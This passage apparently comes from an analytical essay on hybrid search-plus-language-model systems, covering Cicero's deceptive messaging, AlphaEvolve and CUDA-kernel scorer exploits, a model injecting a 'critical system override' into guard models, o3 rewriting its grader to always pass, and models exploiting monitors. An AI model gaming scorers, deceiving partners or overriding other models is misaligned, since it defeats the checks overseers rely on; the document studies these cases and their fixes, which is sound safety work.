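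A stricter account of deception depends on what the speaker intends. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) summarises one such account, which it credits to earlier work. An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, a defender is usually strong but sometimes weak, and an attacker sees only whether the defender stands its ground or retreats. The defender always stands its ground, which hides any weakness. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would honestly retreat when weak, so it intends its bluff to prevent an attack.

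This test gives different results for Cicero's parts. If England's orders were fixed, so that no message could change them, the value filter would give every draft the same estimate and discard none. The filter therefore selects messages for their effect on England's behaviour. The dialogue model, given the same intent, would still write the same drafts. In the example of the broken promise, the planner would have chosen the original withdrawal without needing England to believe anything, so the promise was not a trick, even though Cicero later benefited from it.

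To make Cicero keep its promises, a designer would have to change the planner, for instance by subtracting points for any move that contradicts an earlier message. Training the dialogue model on more honest players would not be enough, because the planner could still change its plan after the dialogue model had reported it accurately. Preventing messages like the girlfriend story would instead require changes to the dialogue model or its filters.

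### Programs that fool their scorers

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. In code search, the objective is a program, and the search can raise its score by exploiting any gap between that program and what the user wants. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve repeatedly found such gaps. Some arose because the scorer checked a condition at only a few points. For example, a scorer that tests only whole numbers would wrongly accept *x*² − *x* as never negative, even though it is −0.25 when *x* is one half.

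Another problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The first checker allowed too much error when comparing distances, so corners placed very close together could pass without solving the problem. *math discovery at scale*, a blog post by Terence Tao, one of the researchers, gives this as an example of AlphaEvolve being "extremely good at locating 'exploits'". The researchers then divided each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If that side is a thousandth of the polygon's width, the error grows a millionfold, so crowding the corners together no longer improves the score. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at equal distances from it, but never four.

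One AlphaEvolve experiment comes close to giving the language model and the evaluator different goals. The task was to cover an *n* × *n* grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt specified a method that worked for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 4, 9 and 16. AlphaEvolve found the best answer for all perfect squares, but a program from one such run performed inconsistently on other sizes. The result therefore matched what the evaluator tested, which was narrower than what the prompt specified. But the two goals didn't conflict, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the prompt specified something the evaluator penalised.

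Exploits can also lead to false public claims. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside analysts could not reproduce them. Sakana then admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, which meant a kernel could be fast without computing the right answer. According to the rest of the statement, copied on a page of notes titled *AI CUDA Engineer*, the system had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana strengthened its tests, apologised and said it would revise its results.

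Oved and colleagues measured how much one exploit can distort a comparison. In a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, the best program from one evolutionary method appeared five times as good as the best independent sample, but it had scheduled only three transactions. After the researchers removed programs that left transactions out, the method's lead fell from 406% to 2%. In another task, programs planned cheap routes for sending data, and the scorer calculated the cost from prices that the programs supplied. Running those programs again gave the same false cost, so the researchers could find the fault only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

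### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker such as Lean is much harder to fool, but it checks only the statement it receives. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes a checker's acceptance as strong evidence if the evaluator is reliable. For a prover, the translation from ordinary mathematics into a formal statement must be reliable too, and AlphaProof's automatic translator often made mistakes.

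Suppose a translator means to write that *n* is an even number greater than 2, but mistakenly adds that *n* is prime. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A prover that finds the contradiction has correctly proved the statement as written. AlphaProof's bias toward short proofs would favour this route over a long argument about the intended problem. AlphaProof trained on automatic translations, so it probably proved many faulty statements as written, but this is an inference from the translator's mistakes, which is weaker evidence than a documented case.

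The fault here lies with the person or system that wrote the statement. The prover can find a contradiction among the assumptions without any tendency to cheat, because looking for one is an ordinary step in mathematics. One partial check is to keep the assumptions and have the prover try to prove the opposite conclusion. If it can prove both, the assumptions contradict each other. This check won't catch a translation that is consistent but differs from the original problem, so someone who knows that problem has to check the translation.

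### Did the proposer stumble on the flaw or look for it?

A hybrid can arrive at an exploit in two ways. In a *chance exploit*, the language model writes a faulty program for ordinary reasons, and selection keeps it because it happens to score well. In a *sought exploit*, the language model aims its proposals at a weakness in the scorer. Both can produce the same program, but they differ in where the goal lies. A chance exploit requires only that the scorer and search loop be directed at a high score, while a sought exploit means that the language model is too.

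A very rare accidental exploit can still come to dominate a search. If one proposal in 10,000 contains an exploit by accident, a search with 8,000 proposals has a 55% chance of producing at least one. Once stored, that proposal becomes a parent for new ones, and the search includes it, with its high score, in later prompts to the language model. In the worst of Oved and colleagues' runs on the transaction task, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit.

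*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes what look like chance exploits in a search for a rule that decides which parts of a long text a language model should keep in limited memory. Two evolved programs kept everything, and the evaluator never checked whether they stayed within the limit. In a later run, the highest-scoring program had changed code that was supposed to stay fixed, because the search software did not enforce that restriction. The search had discarded a legitimate program from an earlier cycle, which the researchers recovered and reported instead. Leaving out the step that shortens a list is an easy mistake, so these cases don't require a model that was trying to cheat.

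*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar case outside mathematics. An evolutionary search looked for prompts that would make a language model produce unsafe answers, and a second model scored the answers. Some of the altered prompts were so unusual that they also confused the scorer, which began marking safe answers as unsafe, and the search then favoured those prompts.

#### Evidence from the model's own reasoning

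The clearest evidence that a system sought an exploit is a proposer that describes the exploit before using it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* gives an example based on a logic puzzle. Three guards stand before doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard tells the truth, one lies, and one is truthful only about certain questions. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that could ask two questions before choosing a door, and cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the complicated questions.

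The language model identified this problem and rephrased the questions, which raised the average to $94. It then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself" by giving the guards instructions that would override their roles. In one question, it claimed that a system error required the guard to tell the truth, and earned $103. In another, it announced a "critical system override" and earned the full $110. The model chose what to attack, and selection then kept the better questions.

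In a related experiment, it is less clear which part was responsible. AlphaEvolve's programs had to guess a hidden mathematical function, and could pay to question a cheap language model that knew the function but had been told not to reveal it. The programs found questions that made the model reveal the answer. These questions may have started as a lucky wording that selection then refined, or as a deliberate attempt to extract the answer.

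Language models can also seek exploits without any evolutionary search around them. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that judged its programming solutions with one that always reported success. It openly explained the scheme, including the trivial program it would submit. METR found some form of reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks. In a hybrid that uses such a model as its proposer, the model could seek exploits from the first cycle.

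Written reasoning is not conclusive, though. Park and colleagues describe a model that gave elaborate reasons for identifying a suspect when its choices had depended on race. A model could likewise exploit a scorer without mentioning it, so finding no stated plan is weaker evidence than finding one.

#### Rates before selection, and stronger models

An investigator can also ask the proposer for many programs without showing it earlier ones, and count how many contain the exploit. A high rate suggests that the model is responsible. If the exploit is rare and becomes common only after selection, the search is more likely responsible. The prompts must not contain exploits, because a model that sees a high-scoring one may copy it without having looked for one. Oved and colleagues generated 8,000 independent programs for each task, which is the kind of sample this test needs. If their unaudited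 comparison included unaudited samples, the fivefold lead suggests that the transaction exploit was rare or absent among them, since a single sample using it could have eliminated that lead.

The information available to the proposer also matters. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that rewrote the software surrounding a language-model agent. The original software scored 46.7 on 30 security tasks. When the proposer could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any change that did not reduce the share of working programs, the system achieved perfect scores, but these were an artefact. The experiment changed both the feedback and the acceptance rule, so it does not show which mattered more. In separate runs of another search system, some programs treated every task as containing the kind of bug common in the practice set.

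Replacing the proposer with a stronger model gives another clue. A stronger model should make fewer accidental mistakes but find more flaws if it is looking for them. This prediction can fail because a stronger model may also write more complicated programs that reach untested parts of the scorer, so the comparison works best alongside reasoning traces and clean samples. The public evidence does not settle the question for the AI CUDA Engineer. Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025) reports that Sakana used several models, including reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, but an exploit in the finished kernel doesn't show why a model wrote it.

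### Repairing the scorer or the proposer

If the exploit arose by chance, fixing the scorer usually removes its advantage. The memory study changed its evaluator to check the length of each list and reran the corrected programs. In the function game, limiting the informed model to "yes" or "no" stopped the leaks, although its answers were often wrong. The study that searched for unsafe prompts replaced numerical scores with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to fool. For mathematical results, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires either a computer-verifiable proof or an expert's confirmation.

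The search also has to discard the exploit, or programs descended from it will remain in the database and in later prompts. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a separate language-model agent reads each successful program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides some support for this approach. The researchers gave coding agents tests that the agents could read and edit, and secretly held back up to ten more. A language model that judged the agents' work detected clear cases of cheating very well, and the hidden tests added little.

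If the proposer went looking for an exploit, it may look for another after the first flaw is fixed. Keeping the evaluation code and its raw output out of the proposer's reach removes some opportunities, but the guards in the logic puzzle were part of the task and could not be hidden. Developers may therefore have to change the model's training. *Steering RL Training* compares several ways of doing this. Penalising attempts that a monitor flagged as exploits reduced exploits more than screening those attempts out, but when the monitor was inaccurate, penalties also harmed the model's coding more. Some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

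## What happens when the search is trained into the language model?

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It proposes steps, checks them and abandons bad ones in a single stream of text, and the reward used to train it is absent when it runs. A developer can fix a flaw in a hybrid's scorer by editing its code, but a reasoning model has no separate scorer to edit. Reasoning models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 without AlphaProof's combination of tree search and Lean. For research mathematics, though, developers usually still run them inside a larger loop.

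### Rewarding the whole chain

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this training in detail. The researchers started with a model that had not yet learned from worked examples of reasoning, and used a short template to make it write its reasoning before its answer. They gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check, and it wrote 16 responses to each question. A response earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the template. Neither reward depended on how the model had reasoned.

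Training then compares each response's reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> with those of the other 15:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

If all 16 follow the template and 4 are correct, each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose a response starts with one method, gets a result that fails when substituted back into the equation, then switches to another method and reaches the right answer. The reward applies to the whole response, so the false start, the check and the switch all become more likely. If all 16 responses are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

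On AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew much longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. An intermediate version, asked to solve √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, squared the equation twice, got a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the beginning. Late in training, the researchers doubled the maximum length of a response to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped, much as a search program improves when it is given more computation.

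### Where the parts of a tree search go

The table compares AlphaProof's search with a single response from a model like DeepSeek's.

| | AlphaProof | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Six tactics at a time for a stored proof state | One continuation at a time; an alternative exists only if the model writes it |
| Scores | A value estimate for each state, and Lean's verdict on each tactic | The model's own written checks |
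| Record of what failed | A tree stored outside the network | The earlier text of the same response |
| Backtracking | A formula picks another branch | The model writes that it will try something else |
| Stopping rule | Lean verifies a proof, or the budget runs out | The model writes a final answer, or reaches the length limit |
| Objective during the run | The theorem, which Lean enforces | The question in the prompt |

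A reasoning model can take steps of any size and invent a check that suits the problem. But its checks can be wrong, and it can stop at a wrong answer because nothing outside the text tests that answer.

DeepSeek's researchers also tried to build an AlphaZero-style tree search around their model. They had the model divide its answers into parts and trained a value model to rate them. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so they capped the number of continuations at each point, and the search tended to get stuck on mediocre ones. The search also depended on the value model, which was hard to train. A related method, which rewards each correct step, failed partly because it is hard to define a step in ordinary reasoning or judge whether it is correct. AlphaProof avoids both difficulties because Lean defines the steps and rejects invalid ones.

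The researchers caution that their failures do not prove that the methods cannot work. They found that tree search can improve a finished model's answers, but they did not get it to keep improving the model through training. *DeepSearch* (2025) returns to using search in training and proposes Monte Carlo tree search as a remedy for a bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

### Olympiad problems without Lean

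For the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind used Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, instead of AlphaProof. Deep Think solved five of the six problems. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model also solved five, and that both scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. A year earlier, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together scored 28, after experts translated the problems by hand.

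In Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the mathematician Eom Sang-il explains that AlphaProof is slow because it has to prove everything in code, including any known theorem missing from Lean's library. Deep Think writes proofs in ordinary language, so it can cite such a theorem without proving it, but a person has to check the proof because Lean can't.

In July 2026, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 got perfect scores on the Olympiad problems, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and the Olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. An investor reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, but Jurnalul notes that AI agents based on Claude graded those four systems' solutions.

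These scores do not show that a single chain of reasoning was enough. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes that advanced systems may try several routes and check them before submitting a proof, and that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had not disclosed enough to compare how much computing they used or how many attempts they made. Xiaohongshu said the rules barred people from choosing among a system's solutions, but a program may have done so.

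### Open problems

Olympiad problems have solutions that a student can find within hours. Asharq Al-Awsat also cites a study in which every model scored below 10% on 25 unpublished research problems. Other 2026 results are much more favourable to general models, but they come from problems that the models solved.

In May, OpenAI said one of its models had solved the planar unit distance problem, which had been open for 80 years. *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company relied on the mathematicians Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom and Timothy Gowers to review the work. In August, OpenAI said an early version of its model Astra had solved ten more open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000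 at the prices of its earlier model Sol. Astra wrote Lean versions only after people had used it to turn the arguments into manuscripts, so Lean was used to confirm the finished arguments, not to guide the search for them.

One of the ten results was that non-sofic groups, a kind of infinite group, exist. The post quotes a commentator who said that Sol and Anthropic's Fable had since proved this in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, at least one of these problems did not need a specialised search loop. However, it helps considerably to know that a problem has a solution within a model's reach, and OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success.

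The largest claim came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its library certified the statement and the proof a day later. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. A person therefore chose the problem and the general direction, so the result doesn't show what a model does alone.

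The proof also illustrates that a checker tests only validity. It was 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines. Lean accepts both. AlphaProof's designers built a preference for short proofs into its reward, but someone using a general model with Lean has to ask for brevity separately.

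### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning might teach a language model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only make it more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second. They used a measure called pass@*k* to compare models before and after this training. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* responses is correct, which becomes more likely as *k* grows, just as the lock machine was more likely to succeed with more draws.

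Suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, while the trained model has a 90% chance of solving the first and no chance of solving the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average, and the original solves 10%. With seven attempts, the original model is slightly ahead, at 52% against 50%, and with 64 it almost always solves both.

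Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and image-based problems. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model's pass@128 (the share of problems solved within 128 attempts) was about 9 points higher before reinforcement learning than after it. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved at the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. On AIME, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

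A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the original model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The researchers also measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's responses. On the two AIME problems they examined, these responses were among the kinds of text the original was most likely to write.

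DeepSeek's researchers see reinforcement learning differently, as a way to find reasoning that human examples do not contain. They applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model released before o1, the first reasoning model, so that it could not have learned to reason this way from such a model's output. Its accuracy on AIME reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. This rules out one source of the reasoning but does not answer Yue and colleagues, because average accuracy can rise while the range of problems the model can solve shrinks.

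A better reply is that the experiments were small. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and one of the coding models was trained for only 832 steps. DeepSeek's main run trained a 671-billion-parameter model for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, more than five million in total. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change their result. AlphaProof's results suggest that it might, since earlier versions could not match the final one even with far more search.

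The order of the problems may matter too. A model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, so it may need to train on easier problems before it can learn from harder ones, as AlphaProof did with its matchmaker. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that curriculum training can take a model beyond what the original model could do.

Both sides agree that distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, can add new abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved more problems than the original model, however many attempts each was allowed. In DeepSeek's comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation and 47.0% after reinforcement learning. The new abilities came from the stronger model, so distillation doesn't explain how that model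 acquired them.

In Yue and colleagues' tests, the original model's success rate with 256 attempts was over 40 percentage points higher than the trained model's with one. A hybrid can benefit from the extra attempts only if something recognises the correct one. Lean can do this with little computation, so a prover that uses Lean may do worse if training narrows the range of proofs its language model proposes. Someone who wants a proof in ordinary language can't read 256 attempts, and benefits more from a model that usually gets it right the first time.

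### Changing an objective that is in the weights

A user can give a reasoning model a different question, just as AlphaProof can receive a negated theorem. But no reward is connected to the model while it runs, so there is none to replace, and researchers have to apply the replacement test during training.

DeepSeek carried out a small version of this test. Its first model often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning because the reward did not depend on readability. For the next model, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reasoning became more readable, but performance dropped slightly. The change took another training run, whereas the equivalent change in AlphaEvolve is a line in the evaluator.

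Mistakes in the reward are also harder to undo. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because models found ways to exploit them during long training. They did use them for general conversation, where they had no simple rule for checking answers, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. A model may keep habits it learned from a faulty judge even after the judge is removed, because researchers can't delete those habits as they could delete a program from AlphaEvolve's database.

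When the search is trained into the language model, investigators can't remove it as a separate component, so they compare versions of the same model from different stages of training. For their mathematical tests, Yue and colleagues chose models that had gone straight from ordinary pretraining to reinforcement learning, so any difference came from that stage. Comparing the first and last versions of DeepSeek-R1 would be less informative, because its training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. To separate the effects of the two, an investigator needs the versions in between, which companies often keep private.

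Researchers can still run some experiments on a finished model. They could make it answer immediately, which removes the written search, or delete the passage where it rejects a method and see whether it returns to that method. Neither experiment would show what the network computes without writing it down. To learn that, researchers need to probe the activations, as Arghal and colleagues did with their maze-solving model.

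### Is the model still only a proposer?

Within a single response, the direction has to come from the weights and the prompt. A language model, however well trained, only proposes tokens, and another program has to keep drawing them and running the model again. But that program has no information about the problem and would run in the same way if the model were writing a recipe. It is no more directed at the answer than the lock machine's generator was at the lock.

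The objection is much stronger for loops that test an answer and then have the model work on it again. Aarhus University, one of whose mathematicians co-wrote the AlphaProof Nexus paper, says the strongest current systems are typically "agentic harnesses", programs that organise the work of general models. This holds for systems that write proofs in Lean and for those that write ordinary proofs.

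Google's AI co-mathematician belongs to the second group. It runs several lines of investigation in parallel, gives the model tools and puts it through cycles of review. Epoch AI tested it on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author helped write that tier, describes its problems as suitable for a professional mathematician or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside it, scored 19% on its own. Epoch entered the problems itself, and the developers did not see them. The loop clearly helped, though some of the gain may have come from more computing.

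In AlphaProof Nexus, each copy of Gemini works in episodes. It ends each one by adding a comment to its unfinished proof on what it has learned, and the next episode starts from there. Tsoukalas and colleagues let the full version continue for up to 3,000 episodes. Lean gives no partial score to an incomplete proof, a problem AlphaEvolve does not have, so a cheaper Gemini model compares unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The search then favours the proofs with the best record.

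The researchers examined the attempts that the cheaper model had rated highest on problems the system failed to solve, and found two recurring faults. Gemini often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved claim that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when explicitly instructed not to. It also relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Lean still marked the claims as unproved, so the loop continued. In an ordinary written proof, a hurried reader might have accepted them.

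Harmonic's prover Aristotle (Achim, Best and colleagues, *Aristotle*, 2025) also works with Lean. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) explains that Aristotle receives a file with some proofs missing and tries to fill them in without altering the rest. In November 2025 it proved one of Erdős's problems in six hours. Bloom commented that it had solved the easier of two versions (Spektrum, *KI-Beweis*, 2025). Terence Tao added that Erdős had left out a condition in two of his papers, and that without it the problem follows from a known result.

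The design of the loop can determine whether a long proof gets finished. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translates entire research papers into Lean. On one paper, Aristotle ran for over 40 hours and left two gaps, which contained the paper's deepest mathematics. LeanMarathon completed the same task in 8,513 lines. An earlier version of its harness had stalled with 26 gaps in 12,910 lines, so the later version did not succeed by producing more text. The comparison with Aristotle is less clear, because the two systems differ in more than their loops.

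Sometimes people run the loop. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger credited GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and finding a lead for their solution of Crouzeix's conjecture, but developed, verified and wrote the final proof themselves. The model's weights made its suggestions useful, but the two mathematicians decided which to pursue and when the proof was complete. A single response ends when the model writes an answer, whether or not it is right, so something outside the model, such as Lean, a harness or a mathematician, is still usually needed to keep the work going until the problem is solved.

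## Do hybrids inherit the strongest agency of either parent?

AlphaZero plans deeply within one game, while a language model covers far more subjects but may drift from its task. A hybrid might combine deep planning with broad coverage, or lose some of each when its designers fit the two parts together.

There are four possible answers. A hybrid could match its stronger parent on every dimension of agency. It could fall to the level of its weaker parent wherever the two parts have to work together, because too little information passes between them. It could take some dimensions from one parent and some from the other, not necessarily from the stronger one each time. Or it could have properties that neither parent has.

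Suppose a search program scores 5 for planning, 1 for breadth and 0 for influencing people, while a language model scores 2, 4 and 3. A hybrid that matched the stronger parent on every score would get 5, 4 and 3, and one that matched the weaker parent would get 2, 1 and 0. A mixture, which matches the stronger parent on some scores and the weaker on others, might get 5, 1 and 3. A hybrid with a new property would score higher than both parents on at least one of these, such as 5 for influencing people. A mixture may also have a new property.

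### Two ways to measure agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency. Underspecification is how far a system can achieve a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if it were designed to achieve a measurable objective. Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another, or on predictions about the distant future.

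A person compiling a literature review with a search engine has to write queries, choose papers, read them and take notes. A more agentic system would need only the topic. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four characteristics and notes that no definition of an AI agent is widely accepted.

Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. They count many factory robots as autonomous but lacking agency, because the robots run for long periods without an operator yet affect only the product they are making.

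Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead use four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy (A) is how much a system does without outside direction. At level 3, it performs most tasks independently but relies on people for critical decisions. Goal complexity (GC) rises from pursuing a single goal directly (level 1) to pursuing it through a complicated sequence of actions (level 2), then to dividing a goal into subgoals (level 3) and balancing many difficult ones (level 4). Generality (G) rises from one task, such as a single game (level 1), to a family of similar tasks (level 2) and then to several domains that need different mental abilities (level 3).

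Efficacy (E) combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Impact scores 1 point if it is constrained, 2 if intermediate and 3 if comprehensive. The environment scores 1 point if it is simulated, 2 if the system can reach it only through people, and 3 if it is physical. The efficacy level is the sum of the two scores minus 1, so a system with a constrained impact on a simulated environment is at level 1, and one with comprehensive control of a physical environment is at level 5.

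### Rating the four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated AlphaGo and two language models, which can represent the two parents, but they did not rate the hybrids. The ratings marked with an asterisk are inferences from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions and the published descriptions of each system, and several could reasonably be a level higher or lower.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
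|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3: chooses every move, but people start and end games | E.1: affects only a Go board | GC.2: one goal, reached through a complex series of moves | G.1: plays only Go |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2: people start each task and check the answer | E.2: affects the world only through its readers | GC.3: responds sensibly to complicated requests | G.3: gives advice, translates and writes code |
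| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3: carries out long series of actions unsupervised | E.3: can also operate a computer | GC.4: coordinates several objectives | G.3: combines language, analysis and computer use |
| Cicero* | A.3: chose its messages and orders in 40 games | E.1–E.2: influences people, but only in a board game | GC.2: seeks a high share of the score | G.1: plays only Diplomacy |
| AlphaGeometry* | A.3: searches for up to 16 rounds without help | E.1: produces only a proof | GC.2: adds a series of points to reach one theorem | G.1: proves only geometry theorems |
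| AlphaProof* | A.3: worked for two to three days on each Olympiad problem it solved | E.1: acts only within Lean | GC.3: splits a theorem into parts and proves each one | G.2: handles several branches of mathematics |
| AlphaEvolve* | A.3: writes and tests thousands of programs in a run | E.3: Google schedules computing jobs with one of its formulas | GC.2: raises the user's score through a series of edits | G.2–G.3: works on matrices, scheduling and encryption |

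The autonomy ratings follow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rating of AlphaGo. They put it at level 3 because it plays without oversight and needs people only to start and end games, fix technical problems and follow tournament rules. A literal reading of the scale would put it at level 1, since a program that only plays Go performs "a single automated task". The hybrids need a similar amount of help during a run.

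Efficacy depends on what people do with a system's results. AlphaProof would reach level 2 if mathematicians relied on its proofs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have very different profiles in different environments or with different tools.

Two of the published ratings are questionable. AlphaGo is rated level 1 for efficacy, but the scale could put its complete mastery of a simulated board at level 3. ChatGPT-3.5 is rated level 3 for goal complexity, which requires dividing a goal into subgoals, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex requests.

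AlphaEvolve's generality is the hardest to rate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its use on code that computes with encrypted data, and *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes its use on a problem in algebraic geometry. These subjects have little in common, which suggests level 3, but every task has the same structure, a program with an automatic score, which fits the definition of level 2.

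### Does any hybrid match its stronger parent?

If ChatGPT-3.5 is the language parent, the higher parent levels on the four dimensions are A.3, E.2, GC.3 and G.3. AlphaEvolve comes closest, falling one level short on goal complexity. Even that gap is debatable, because in the matrix multiplication run its language models rewrote the loss, an intermediate goal that served the user's score. AlphaProof matches the higher parent level on goal complexity but not on generality, while Cicero and AlphaGeometry fall two levels short on generality.

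Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, taken as the language parent, equals AlphaGo on autonomy and exceeds it on the other three scales. No hybrid reaches Claude's level of goal complexity. By these ratings, a search program can gain agency from a language model, but a general language model usually loses some when designers build it into a hybrid with a fixed task.

This result depends heavily on what the scales leave out. They do not directly measure how far ahead a system plans or how reliably it achieves its goal, which are AlphaGo's greatest strengths. Chan and colleagues' list includes goal-directedness and long-term planning, and a search system like AlphaGo would probably score higher on those than a chat model from 2022.

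AlphaProof keeps most of the search parent's strength, since it can work on one theorem for days, but Cicero keeps less. Although Chan and colleagues list Cicero among systems whose goals require long-horizon planning, its planner examines only the current turn and relies on the value function for the rest of the game. It therefore looks less far ahead than AlphaZero. It also covers fewer subjects than an ordinary language model, so it is weaker than each parent in the area where that parent is strongest.

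None of the hybrids chooses its own final goal. Even AlphaEvolve, which accepts many different objectives, cannot modify the evaluation function, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* notes. Neither parent could choose its final goal either. AlphaGo cannot choose a goal outside Go, and ChatGPT-3.5 waits for a person to give it a task.

### What passes between the parts

Cicero's planner influences what the dialogue model writes almost entirely through intents, which list moves for Cicero and for the player it is messaging. The planner chooses from at most 35 candidate actions for each player, so in any given position it can send at most 35 × 35 = 1,225 different instructions about the current turn. No intent can tell the dialogue model to find out whether England is talking to Russia, or to explain why Cicero left Belgium. The dialogue model may still write such messages, because people do. Bakhtin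 and colleagues acknowledge that intents limited Cicero's ability to ask questions, explain its actions or reveal information strategically.

They considered richer intents, which could have specified a message's tone or included a third player's moves. But these were harder to label in the records of human games, harder for the planner to select, and more likely to give the dialogue model instructions unlike any it was trained on.

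The conversation also passes little information to the planner. If England proposes an alliance for the rest of the game, the planner receives only a changed prediction of the moves that England and Cicero will make this turn. The proposal stays in the conversation, where it can affect later predictions by the model of human play, but the planner has no separate record of the alliance.

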